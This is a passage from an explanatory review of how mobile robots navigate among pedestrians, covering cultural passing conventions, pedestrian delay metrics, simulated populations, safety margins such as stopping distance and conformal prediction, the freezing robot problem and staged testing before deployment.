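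In *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds*, Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues (2009) had 40 people walk along a corridor 1.75 metres wide in Bordeaux. When another participant stood still in the middle, walkers slightly preferred to pass on the right. When two participants walked towards each other, the preference was much stronger, because each person's small move to the right made it easier for the other to do the same. A robot that stands in a corridor and records how people go around it may therefore underestimate this preference, and would learn more by watching people pass each other.

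To reproduce the preference, Moussaïd and colleagues added a small bias to the angle at which the social force model steers one walker around another. They note that the bias would have the opposite sign in Japan, where people prefer the left.

Zanlungo, Ikeda and Kanda (2012), in *A Microscopic “Social Norm” Model*, tracked pedestrians in three underground corridors in Osaka for about six hours each. People strongly tended to keep left in all three, and they tended to overtake on the right. An engineer who mirrors the passing rule for Japan must therefore also mirror the overtaking rule. Roads have similar linked rules. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) notes that the turn across oncoming traffic is a left turn in the United States but a right turn in Britain and Japan.

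In Zanlungo and colleagues' model, each simulated walker plans as if the other person were about to move to their own left, and moves left too. When overtaking, the same expectation leads the walker to pass on the right. Because this bias is an expectation, it resembles a convention in Lewis's sense. The researchers compared the model's densities and speeds with those they had measured. In the better of their two crowd models, the error was 0.059 without a bias, 0.037 with a bias for avoidance only, and 0.032 with a bias for both avoidance and overtaking.

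Preferences can be much weaker than in the Osaka corridors. In *Go left or right?* (2019), participants crossed a circle to the opposite side, and 68.75 per cent of the recorded paths went around on the right. One participant went left in every experiment. In *Experimental study on the evading behavior of individual pedestrians* (2019), 17 to 20 of 32 walkers in Japan passed to the left of each obstacle. Even if people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 would occur about one time in five.

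A weak preference takes much longer to detect. Suppose a robot starts with even odds between a keep-left convention and no preference, and changes sides only when the odds reach 20 to 1 in favour of the convention. If people with the convention keep left 95 per cent of the time, the robot needs about six independent passes on average. If they keep left 62.5 per cent of the time, as in the 20-to-12 split, it needs about 95 passes.

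There is only weak evidence that the side of the road people drive on influences how they walk. In *An investigation of left/right driving rules on deviations while walking* (2017), Thomas, Churches and colleagues had Swiss and Australian students carry a tray through a doorway. On average, the Swiss passed 6.4 millimetres to the right of centre and the Australians 1.3 millimetres, but the overall difference between the countries was not statistically significant. A difference of a few millimetres would not matter in practice for a robot.

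It is also unclear how much people mind a robot keeping to the unusual side. *Evaluating the comfort of robot paths in varying-width corridors* cites an earlier finding that national driving rules did not significantly affect how observers judged a robot that followed a wall, but observers don't have to get past the robot. In the newer study, the participants were all Japanese and the researchers did not mirror the corridors, so they could not tell whether people disliked one side or the shape of the path.

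### Distance and patience

Preferred distances also differ significantly by country, age and gender, according to a large study by Sorokowska and colleagues (2017) cited by Marpally and colleagues. They vary a lot within a country too. In *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?*, 614 people in Croatia marked on a drawing how close others could come before they felt uncomfortable. The average before the COVID-19 pandemic was 109 centimetres for a stranger, 90 for an acquaintance and 76 for a close person.

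The standard deviation for strangers was 29 centimetres. If the answers were roughly normally distributed, about a third of these people would want more than 1.2 metres from a stranger, and about one in six would accept less than 80 centimetres. A robot that keeps to the national average would therefore come too close for many people. These preferences are for distance from other people, and they may differ for a robot.

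Researchers can compare the habits of people from different countries by putting them in the same virtual street. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) analyses an experiment with 60 participants in each country, who wore headsets and physically walked across a virtual road between moving cars. The median wait before crossing was 9.5 seconds in Germany and 12.7 seconds in Japan. The participants in Japan also let more gaps in the traffic go by and accepted larger gaps on average.

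A cue that works in one population, such as walking speed, can mislead in another. Within each country, faster walkers tended to accept shorter gaps. But the participants in Japan accepted longer gaps than those in Germany, even though they walked slightly faster, with a median of 1.48 m/s compared with 1.43. A predictor that had learned the pattern in Germany would therefore wrongly predict shorter gaps in Japan.

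Other pedestrians also influenced participants differently in Germany and Japan. In some trials, virtual pedestrians crossed alongside the participant, and the one in front chose a risky four-second gap in traffic. The median gap that German participants accepted fell from 6.5 seconds to 5.5. In Japan, the median stayed at 6.5, although the more daring participants accepted shorter gaps. A vehicle that learned in Germany how people follow each other across the road would have to relearn it in Japan. The participants came from one city in each country and faced cars, so the figures should not be generalised to whole nations or to delivery robots.

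### Trained models in new places

Marpally and colleagues recorded a dataset that can be used to test existing models on people from several countries. Teams at eight sites in five countries drove robots through crowds and filmed pedestrians from above, producing 29 hours of robot data and 43.5 hours of overhead tracking. Seven of the sites were university campuses and one was a science museum.

Researchers trained five trajectory predictors on the ETH and UCY recordings. Each predictor saw 3.2 seconds of a person's path and made 20 guesses about the next 4.8 seconds. The newest predictor's best guess was off by an average of 0.21 metres on the familiar recordings and 0.31 metres on new ones. The error on the new recordings rose to 0.54 metres when the researchers excluded slow and stationary people, whose paths were easier to predict.

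They also tested two navigation models trained on an earlier dataset called SCAND. The path predicted by one of them, ViNT, ended 0.46 metres from where the human driver had gone in SCAND and 0.85 metres away in the new data. But ViNT's error was almost as large, 0.83 metres, on MuSoHu, another dataset it had not trained on. The other model did slightly worse on MuSoHu than on the new data.

The tests therefore show that models lose accuracy outside their training data, but not that culture is the cause. The new sites also differed in crowding, camera position and what people were doing. Visitors to the museum, for example, walked slowly and stopped to look at exhibits. To isolate the effect of which side people keep to, researchers would have to mirror the recordings or compare similar corridors in countries with different conventions.

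### Pedestrian burden

A robot can reach its goal just as quickly in a new population while causing more trouble for the people around it. Pedestrian burden measures this trouble as the delay, detour or stopping that the robot causes. For delay, the calculation is

ΔT = T(with the robot) − T(without the robot)

where T is the time a person takes to get where they are going. Suppose ten people each need 20 seconds to walk along a pavement. With a robot there, nine of them take 20.5 seconds and one, stuck behind it, takes 27. The mean delay is 1.15 seconds, which sounds harmless. The worst-decile delay, which is the average for the most delayed tenth of people, is seven seconds.

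A change in the population can also change which robot is better. In the following invented example, one robot reacts late and the other pulls aside early and waits.

| People | Robot | Robot's travel time | Mean delay to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | Reacts late | 23 s | 1.2 s |
| Unhurried | Pulls aside early | 28 s | 0.9 s |
| Hurried | Reacts late | 22 s | 0.8 s |
| Hurried | Pulls aside early | 29 s | 1.1 s |

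The robot that reacts late is faster among both hurried and unhurried people. The robot that pulls aside delays unhurried people less than the late-reacting robot does, but it delays hurried people more, so the ranking by delay reverses. An engineer who tested only with unhurried people would choose the robot that pulls aside, which would be the wrong choice for a railway station at rush hour.

### The same encounters with different people

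In *PopNavShift*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often such reversals happen in simulation. They began with 600 synthetic personas, which are invented descriptions of people's time pressure, patience, attitude to risk, mobility and so on. They gave each description to a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and asked how that person would act in eight kinds of encounter with a robot, for example by slowing down, yielding or taking a detour. A fixed formula turned the answers into seven settings for a simulated pedestrian, including a preferred speed from 0.6 to 1.8 m/s, a clearance from 0.3 to 1.2 metres and a reaction delay from 0.15 to 1.2 seconds.

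The researchers used these settings to form eight populations. One combined all 600 personas, and in another everyone had the same median settings. Four others consisted, respectively, of people under high time pressure, people who needed mobility support, very cautious people and people who distrusted robots. The last two contained the same 202 personas, with little or no time pressure in one and a deadline in the other.

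Each of the eight populations encountered a robot under three different controllers. The reactive controller adjusted its path only when a conflict was imminent, the early-yielding controller pulled aside and waited, and the third used ORCA. The pedestrians also moved according to ORCA, with an added layer that applied their individual settings. The layouts covered pavements, crossings, bottlenecks, obstructions and head-on encounters. There were 104 combinations of layout, width, crowding and robot speed, with three versions of each, making 312 episodes. Running every episode with each population and controller gave 7,488 robot runs. Another 2,496 runs without a robot provided the baseline for the delays.

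The averages over all the runs were as follows.

| Outcome | Reactive | Early yielding | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot reached its goal | 90.3% | 81.5% | 87.8% |
| Robot hit a pedestrian | 2.6% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Robot's travel time | 22.9 s | 28.4 s | 24.2 s |
| Mean delay to pedestrians | 1.25 s | 1.06 s | 0.65 s |
| Worst-decile delay | 5.13 s | 4.42 s | 2.80 s |

The controller designed to give way most readily hit pedestrians most often and took the longest. ORCA caused the least delay to people, but it hit walls or other fixed objects in 7.1 per cent of runs.

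Tan and colleagues compared every pair of controllers in each of the 104 combinations and counted how often their order changed from one population to another.

| Ranked by | The 202 personas with and without a deadline | All 28 pairs of populations | All 28 pairs, without failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's travel time | 8.6% | 8.7% | 5.0% |
| Mean pedestrian delay | 22.4% | 25.8% | 21.5% |
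| Worst-decile delay | 23.9% | 24.8% | 22.1% |

As in the invented example, the deadline reduced pedestrian delay with the reactive controller and increased it with early yielding. It also reduced delay with ORCA. Pulling aside presumably does little to help a person in a hurry if the manoeuvre itself gets in their way.

The percentages do not show how large the reversals were. Two controllers counted as tied on pedestrian delay only if they were within 0.02 seconds of each other, so a change from 0.03 seconds ahead to 0.03 seconds behind counted as a reversal. On average, the controllers differed by at most 0.6 seconds in mean delay but by up to 5.5 seconds in travel time. Rankings by delay may have reversed more often than rankings by travel time partly because the controllers' delays were closer to begin with.

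Another test suggests that chance differences between individuals account for some of the reversals. The researchers randomly reassigned the complete sets of motion settings among the personas and re-formed five of the populations, which should have removed most systematic differences between the groups. Rankings by mean delay still reversed in 19.8 per cent of comparisons, down from 28.4 per cent. The deadline test is more reliable in this respect because the same persona stood in the same place in both conditions.

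### Narrow pavements and failed runs

Tan and colleagues also measured how much pedestrian delay depended on the population at each width. For each controller and encounter, they subtracted the lowest mean delay among the eight populations from the highest. The average difference fell from 2.23 seconds in spaces 1.8 metres wide to 0.50 seconds in spaces 4.2 metres wide. People's habits seem to matter more where there is little room to go around the robot.

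A second analysis weakens that conclusion. Robots failed more often in narrow spaces, and a robot stuck in a bottleneck can delay everyone behind it. When the researchers kept only the encounters that all the controllers completed, the effect of the population no longer fell steadily as the space got wider. So part of the apparent effect of width coincided with robots failing. Those failures still matter on a real pavement, where people have to get past the stuck robot. Engineers may reduce the burden in narrow places more by preventing robots from getting stuck than by adapting them to each population.

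### What the simulated populations can show

None of the three controllers learned from people or from practice, so the experiment did not test a learned policy. The populations differed only in traits such as speed, caution and willingness to yield. They did not differ in their passing convention, because the simulator separately set, for each episode, the side on which pedestrians tried to pass the robot.

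Tan and colleagues also invented the people, and did not calibrate the settings against records of the circumstances, answers and movements of the same real people. They warn that the populations do not represent particular cities or cultures, and that the deadline test does not measure how deadlines affect real pedestrians. The robots knew exactly where nearby people were, and the simulator did not include groups or the shape of mobility aids such as wheelchairs.

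Changing the assumptions altered the size of the result but not its direction. With a different language model, the deadline reversed 25.6 per cent of rankings by mean delay and 9.1 per cent of those by travel time. Changing the formula for pedestrian movement made a larger difference. In a smaller set of encounters, 10.5 per cent of the rankings by mean delay reversed with ORCA pedestrians, and 35.2 per cent with pedestrians who responded to visual cues. In both cases, only about 3 per cent of the rankings by travel time reversed.

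The experiment is therefore good evidence that testing with a single simulated population can lead to choosing the wrong controller for another, especially if the aim is to avoid delaying people. It does not show that a learned convention fails when the population changes.

### People who react to the robot itself

The robot's presence can change the behaviour it is supposed to learn from. In the recordings by Marpally and colleagues, people in Japan walked holding on to suitcase-shaped robots. Passers-by responded mainly to the person and hardly to the robot. A policy trained on those recordings may steer the robot as if people will make way, as they did for its human companion, but they may not do so when the robot is alone.

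The robot's size may also matter. In Singapore, the team remotely controlled a robot dog no more than 40 centimetres tall, while the robot in Spain was 1.33 metres tall. Operators of both could play the phrase "Attention! Robot Here" when they thought somebody might not have noticed the robot. They used it across a wider range of crowding and available space with the dog, perhaps because people overlook a small robot more easily. The sites also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a policy that works on a tall robot could give people too little time to react when engineers install it on a short one.

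A robot can detect that somebody slowed down or stepped aside, but it cannot determine whether they would have done so anyway. The formula for pedestrian delay requires a comparison run without the robot, which a simulator can produce on demand. In a real hospital corridor, staff would have to compare many journeys on days with and without the robot, and would get only an average delay for the corridor, not the delay to a particular patient.

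## Keeping people safe when the learned convention is wrong

A hospital may need weeks of comparisons to discover that its robot follows the wrong convention, and people have to be safe in the meantime. A convention makes a robot predictable only to people who share it. In a corridor where people keep right, most can guess where a robot on the right will go next. But the robot also has to be physically safe around a visitor who is used to keeping left and may guess wrong, and around a child or someone reading a phone, who may not guess at all.

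Engineers limit what the learned policy can make the robot do. The policy proposes a speed and direction, and a simpler program checks them against the distances the sensors measure, then slows or stops the robot if necessary. These limits don't depend on which side people pass on, so they still apply when the policy has learned the wrong side.

### Stopping in time

The most basic limit is the stopping distance. A robot moving at speed v, which takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate a, travels

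d = vt + v²/(2a)

before it stops. The table assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared. The last column shows how far a person walking at 1.3 m/s would come towards the robot in the meantime.

| Robot's speed | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Stopping distance | Distance the person walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 m/s | 0.39 m | 0.56 m | 0.95 m | 1.52 m |
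| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.08 m | 0.23 m | 0.82 m |

To stop before they meet, the robot moving at walking speed has to start reacting when the person is about 2.5 metres away. At 0.5 m/s, it needs about 1.1 metres. Slowing down helps so much because braking distance depends on the square of the speed.

The same calculation gives a speed limit for places with a poor view. If the robot can see only one metre past a doorway, and somebody could be walking towards it just out of sight, it has to slow to about 0.46 m/s. Engineers should measure the braking rate with the robot loaded and on the actual floor, since a tray of soup or a wet surface may rule out hard braking. Even after the robot stops, the person may walk into it, though usually with less force than if both were moving.

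### Limiting how fast the gap can close

A robot that only ever brakes at the last moment is safe but unpleasant to be near. A control barrier condition slows it gradually instead. Engineers choose a function h that is positive when the situation is safe, such as the distance to the nearest person minus a required minimum, and allow only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ sets how quickly the gap may close. With γ at 1 per second, the gap may shrink by at most 2 m/s when the person is 2 metres beyond the minimum, and by at most 0.5 m/s when they are half a metre beyond it. The permitted closing speed falls towards zero with the gap, so a robot that always satisfies the condition never crosses the minimum.

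The condition limits the combined movement of the robot and the person, but the robot controls only its own. If a person one metre beyond the minimum distance approaches at 1.3 m/s, the robot has to back away at 0.3 m/s, which it can't do with a wall behind it. The calculation also uses the person's velocity, so the guarantee depends on what engineers assume about how people move. If they assume that people will keep their current velocity, somebody who turns suddenly can break the condition before the robot responds. If they assume that anyone might rush at the robot at 2 m/s, even a stationary robot fails the condition whenever a person is less than two metres beyond the minimum.

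### Margins that grow when forecasts fail

Engineers can estimate how wrong such assumptions are from the robot's own experience. Conformal prediction turns a forecaster's past errors into a margin. If about 90 of the last 100 forecasts were within 0.3 metres of where the person actually went, the robot draws a circle of that radius around its next forecast and stays out of it. The circle will contain the person at least 90 per cent of the time, provided the errors are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. A crowd that starts to hurry breaks this assumption, because the later errors are larger than the earlier ones.

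Adaptive versions update the radius after each forecast:

new radius = old radius + g(m − 0.1)

Here m is 1 if the person ended up outside the circle and 0 otherwise, and g sets the speed of adjustment. With g at 0.1 metres, each miss adds 9 centimetres to the radius and each success removes 1, so the radius settles where about one forecast in ten misses. If the radius is 0.2 metres when a person breaks into a run and the error jumps to 0.5 metres, the next four forecasts will miss before the circle is large enough.

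After people's behaviour changes, the method no longer guarantees a 90 per cent chance of covering the next forecast. It guarantees that rate only as an average over a long period, so the misses may all come in the few seconds when somebody is running, which is when the margin matters most.

The robot's plan also affects the forecaster's errors, because people respond to what the robot does. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, account for this by simulating how people would react to the planned movement, measuring the forecaster's errors in that simulation, and planning again with new margins based on those errors. The reliability of those margins depends on whether the simulated people react as real people would.

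### Testing the margins with unfamiliar pedestrians

In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built adaptive margins into a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The simulated robot had to cross a 12-metre square among 20 people who moved according to ORCA and ignored the robot. The policy received forecasts of their movement and the size of each margin. Training maximised the usual reward while keeping the robot's average total intrusion into the margins per episode close to a set limit.

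The researchers then changed how the people behaved. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision for three versions of the robot.

| Simulated people | No margins | Margins as information only | Margins and a limit on intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 7.3% | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| One in five can move at up to 2 m/s | 25.8% | 23.0% | 12.8% |
| Moving by social forces | 4.3% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
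| Walking in tight groups | 28.9% | 16.9% | 5.7% |

Just giving the policy information about the margins helped much less than limiting how far it could intrude on them. The full method was slower, averaging 17.5 seconds per successful run in the training conditions, compared with 12.9 without margins. It worked about as well with straight-line forecasts of people's movement as with learned ones, which suggests that the margins compensated for crude forecasts.

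But when people were hurrying, even the full method led to a collision with someone in about one run in eight, more than four times as often as in training. The social-force test was easier than the training conditions for all three versions, so it provides little evidence about robustness.

In a more worrying test, Yao and colleagues trained the full method among people who avoided the robot. The robot then collided with such people in 0.9 per cent of runs, and with people who ignored it in 49.5 per cent. When the method was trained among people who ignored the robot, the rates were 0.1 and 2.9 per cent respectively. This fits what Wang and colleagues found with social-force pedestrians, and it shows that adaptive margins don't protect people if the policy has learned to depend on them moving aside. The limit on intrusion shapes the policy during training but isn't enforced afterwards.

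### Checking each plan before the robot moves

*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate check while the robot is running. A planner proposes a short path, and a second program tests whether the path stays outside the current margins. If it doesn't, the program tests a list of alternatives, such as slowing, holding still or braking in a turn. If none passes, the robot brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action.

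The researchers prove a limit on how often the robot can be closer to somebody than the required distance:

share of moments too close ≤ δ + r + (share with an undetected person) + (share with no certified action)

Here δ is the target miss rate of the forecasts, and r is an allowance for the time the margins take to settle. If δ is 10 per cent, the robot overlooks somebody 5 per cent of the time, and it has no certified action another 10 per cent of the time, then the limit is 25 per cent before r is added. The allowance also shrinks slowly. With the formula's main constant set to 1 for illustration, r is 23 per cent after 1,000 steps and still 11 per cent after a million. The robot may do much better than the limit, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

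In simulated crowds of 4 to 12 people, the robot reached its goal in at least 80 per cent of trials in every setting and collided in no more than 10 per cent. But each setting had only ten trials, and in a separate comparison with eight people the collision rate was 20 per cent. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration ignores errors in detecting people and in estimating the robot's own position, so a margin around a forecast can't protect a person the robot hasn't detected.

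That comparison also included an older adaptive method whose margins repeatedly grew without limit when the crowd's behaviour changed. The robot using it reached its goal in only 20 per cent of trials, because the margins often left it no acceptable path.

### When caution stops the robot

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) call this failure the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements.

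A single person can be enough to make a robot treat a passable corridor as blocked. Suppose someone 0.6 metres wide is walking down the middle of a three-metre corridor towards a robot 0.7 metres wide. The robot can pass along either wall with half a metre to spare. But if its forecast of where the person will be in three seconds has a margin of error of 0.6 metres, both sides look blocked. The person would probably move over by half a step, which would leave plenty of room.

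More accurate forecasts of each person would not necessarily solve this. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports the argument that a robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's path exactly, if its planner ignores how people and robots make room for each other. In a dense crowd, there may be no gap for the robot to move into until someone makes room.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues argue in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* that a robot can avoid freezing by anticipating this cooperation. In their experiments, a planner that modelled cooperation did about as well as human operators at close to one person per square metre. A planner without such a model behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a simple reactive planner failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

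But a robot that expects cooperation is dangerous when people don't cooperate, as the 49.5 per cent collision rate shows. The two findings are compatible if the robot uses the expectation only to choose a route. It can head for a gap it expects to open, but slowly enough to stop if the gap stays closed.

### Following the flow of people

A robot can also follow people through gaps they have already opened, so that it doesn't have to open its own. In *HiCrowd*, a 2026 paper for the robotics conference ICRA, Zhu, Yang and colleagues trained a robot to join the flow of a crowd. A program groups nearby people by position, direction and speed. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then picks a point for the robot to head towards, and a short-range planner steers it there while keeping away from people. The robot earns reward for approaching its goal and for matching the speed and direction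 of a nearby group.

The researchers tested it in scenes from the ETH and UCY recordings, once with simulated pedestrians that used ORCA to react to the robot and once with pedestrians replayed from the recordings. Each test had 500 episodes.

| Robot | Collisions, reactive people | Collisions, replayed people | Ran out of time, replayed people | Time spent stationary, replayed people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
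| HiCrowd | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Its short-range planner alone | 0% | 9% | 15% | 5.6% |
| ORCA | 0% | 26% | 13% | 4.4% |
| CrowdAttn, a learned policy | 0% | 44% | 1% | 0.5% |

None of the robots collided with reactive people, so that test could not show which was safer. Among replayed people, following the flow nearly eliminated freezing but did not reduce collisions compared with the short-range planner alone. In denser artificial crowds that also ignored the robot, HiCrowd's collision rate was 1 per cent and the planner's was 9 per cent. Everyone in those crowds walked in a straight line at a constant speed, as the planner assumes, so the low rate may not carry over to real crowds.

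The team then took the robot, without further training, to a busy science museum, which the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat identifies as Miraikan in Tokyo. In 20 trials, often with about ten people nearby, they saw no collisions or freezing. With so few trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. A supervisor walked with the robot, which moved only while somebody held its handle, and the researchers say they would not have been allowed to run the trials otherwise. Visitors may have made way for the supervisor, as passers-by did in the recordings by Marpally and colleagues. The robot also ran at Expo 2025 in Osaka, but the researchers report no figures for those runs.

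Asharq Al-Awsat describes a trial in which the group ahead of a robot suddenly veered right and the robot followed, although it couldn't see why they had turned. A few seconds later, a large crowd appeared from the opposite direction. The robot had picked up useful information from the movement of the people in front.

The robot would probably have followed them just as readily towards a staircase. The reward doesn't account for whether a group is heading somewhere safe for a robot. Zhu and colleagues chose a wide, open area for the museum trials and leave walls and other fixed obstacles to future work. The goal would eventually draw the robot away from a group going the wrong way, but perhaps not before it reached an escalator or a kerb. DeepMind's agent had the same weakness when it followed an anti-expert, though it lost only points. A flow-following robot therefore needs a map of places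 it must never enter, and that map has to override the point the policy chooses.

### Explicit rules for the planner

In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) tested a system for rules more complicated than a forbidden area on a map, with exceptions, priorities and duties to repair a violation. They wrote the rules in defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule such as "keep out of the centre" holds unless a higher-ranking rule permits entry.

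In the experiment, which involved no people, a simulated robot arm pushed a cube across a grid of nine cells to the opposite side. The centre cell was off limits unless a sign turned green. A neural network predicted the result of each possible push, and a smaller network estimated from that prediction where the cube would end up. The planner then discarded any push whose estimated result broke the rules.

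The cube stayed out of forbidden cells in about 11 per cent of 400 episodes without the rules and in 64.7 per cent with them. But with the rules it reached its goal in only 66.2 per cent of episodes, down from almost 100 per cent, partly because a violation turned the sign red and the rules then forbade all movement. In another version, the planner could break a rule but incurred a penalty for doing so. It reached the goal in 96 per cent of episodes but obeyed the centre-cell rule in only about 45 per cent. Designers who put a convention into a reward as a penalty accept a similar trade-off between obeying the convention and reaching the goal.

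Most of the remaining violations came from errors in estimating the cube's position. When the researchers supplied the exact position, compliance rose to 93 per cent. The estimates were wrong by 3 centimetres on average, but in the worst 1 per cent of cases they were wrong by at least 19 centimetres, which is more than the width of a cell. A safety margin of 4 centimetres around the cube raised compliance to 88.7 per cent, and the success rate rose too.

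The errors also caused false alarms. The rules triggered a command for the cube to leave the forbidden cell 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not in it. In a corridor, a robot that misjudged its position might swerve across somebody's path to correct a violation that had not happened.

The wording of a rule can matter as much as perception. In the same episodes, compliance with the centre-cell rule was 65.5 per cent if no part of the cube was allowed to cross the cell at any time, and 97.8 per cent if the rule applied only to the cube's centre and only when the cube was at rest. An engineer who writes a "keep right" rule similarly has to decide whether the whole robot must stay right of the middle, and whether the rule applies during overtaking.

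Rules are easy to change, which would suit a robot that moves between buildings. Nagahisa and colleagues needed thousands of simulated practice episodes to teach a robot a new side rule, whereas Waldner and colleagues added a rule in the middle of an episode. In 152 of their 400 episodes, the cube was in the centre when the new rule arrived, usually because the old rules had allowed it there, and it then had to leave. A repair rule got it out by the next step in 114 of these episodes. It would be safer to change a robot's local rules while it is parked.

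The logic took 17 milliseconds per decision, but the planner took 12.5 seconds per action. Somebody walking at 1.3 m/s covers 16 metres in that time, so a rule layer for a corridor would need a much faster planner. The rule layer also can't replace the stopping distance, because a rule about people works only if the robot has located them.

### What the safety standard covers

ISO 13482, published in 2014, is the international safety standard for service robots. A revision was at the final-draft stage in mid-2026. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the revision covers robots for personal and professional use and bases its requirements on the conditions under which robots and people come into physical contact. It also adds information on functional safety, which is whether parts such as brakes and sensors reliably perform their safety functions. It excludes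 industrial and medical robots.

An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), has no requirements for robots that take part in road traffic or carry people, so a delivery robot would need other rules for crossing roads.

The revision's abstract does not mention passing sides, queues, politeness or the delay that a robot causes, so a buyer can't assume that a robot certified to the standard follows local conventions. The emphasis on physical contact is reasonable in a standard for many countries, which can share a limit on contact but not a passing rule. But each hospital or city then has to test social behaviour for itself.

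### A staged test before deployment

In the Nautilus interview *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot* (2026), Sharmita Dey of ETH Zurich recommends teaching robots through controlled experiences before letting them learn in the real world, with people supervising throughout. She does not describe a test procedure, but the experiments suggest the following order.

1. **Simulated people who ignore the robot.** Engineers include people who hurry and people in groups. They reject any policy that is safe only when others move aside.
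2. **Simulated people with different habits.** Engineers mirror the passing side and vary speed and patience, because PopNavShift found that the better controller for one population can be the worse one for another. They record delays to people as well as collisions.
3. **Deliberate faults.** Engineers hide people from the sensors, shift the robot's estimate of its position and lead it towards stairs. The lower limits have to stop it even when the policy proposes to drive on.
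4. **A closed area with volunteers.** Engineers first measure the stopping distance with a full load and nobody nearby. They then invite people who have never met the robot, and ask some to keep to the unusual side or look at a phone.
5. **Supervised use at low speed.** The supervisor carries a remote stop button and stays far enough away that people respond to the robot alone. Engineers raise the speed only after reviewing near misses, complaints and how often people had to step aside.

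The last stage takes a long time. If a robot has no collisions in n independent encounters, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that the true collision rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a collision, or 56 hours if the robot meets people as often as the SACSoN robot did, and engineers have to start again if they change the policy. Even one collision per 1,000 encounters would mean one every 19 hours of driving. Testing on this scale can reveal a bad policy, but it can't show that serious injuries are rare enough, so the robot has to be slow and light enough that its collisions are unlikely to injure anyone.
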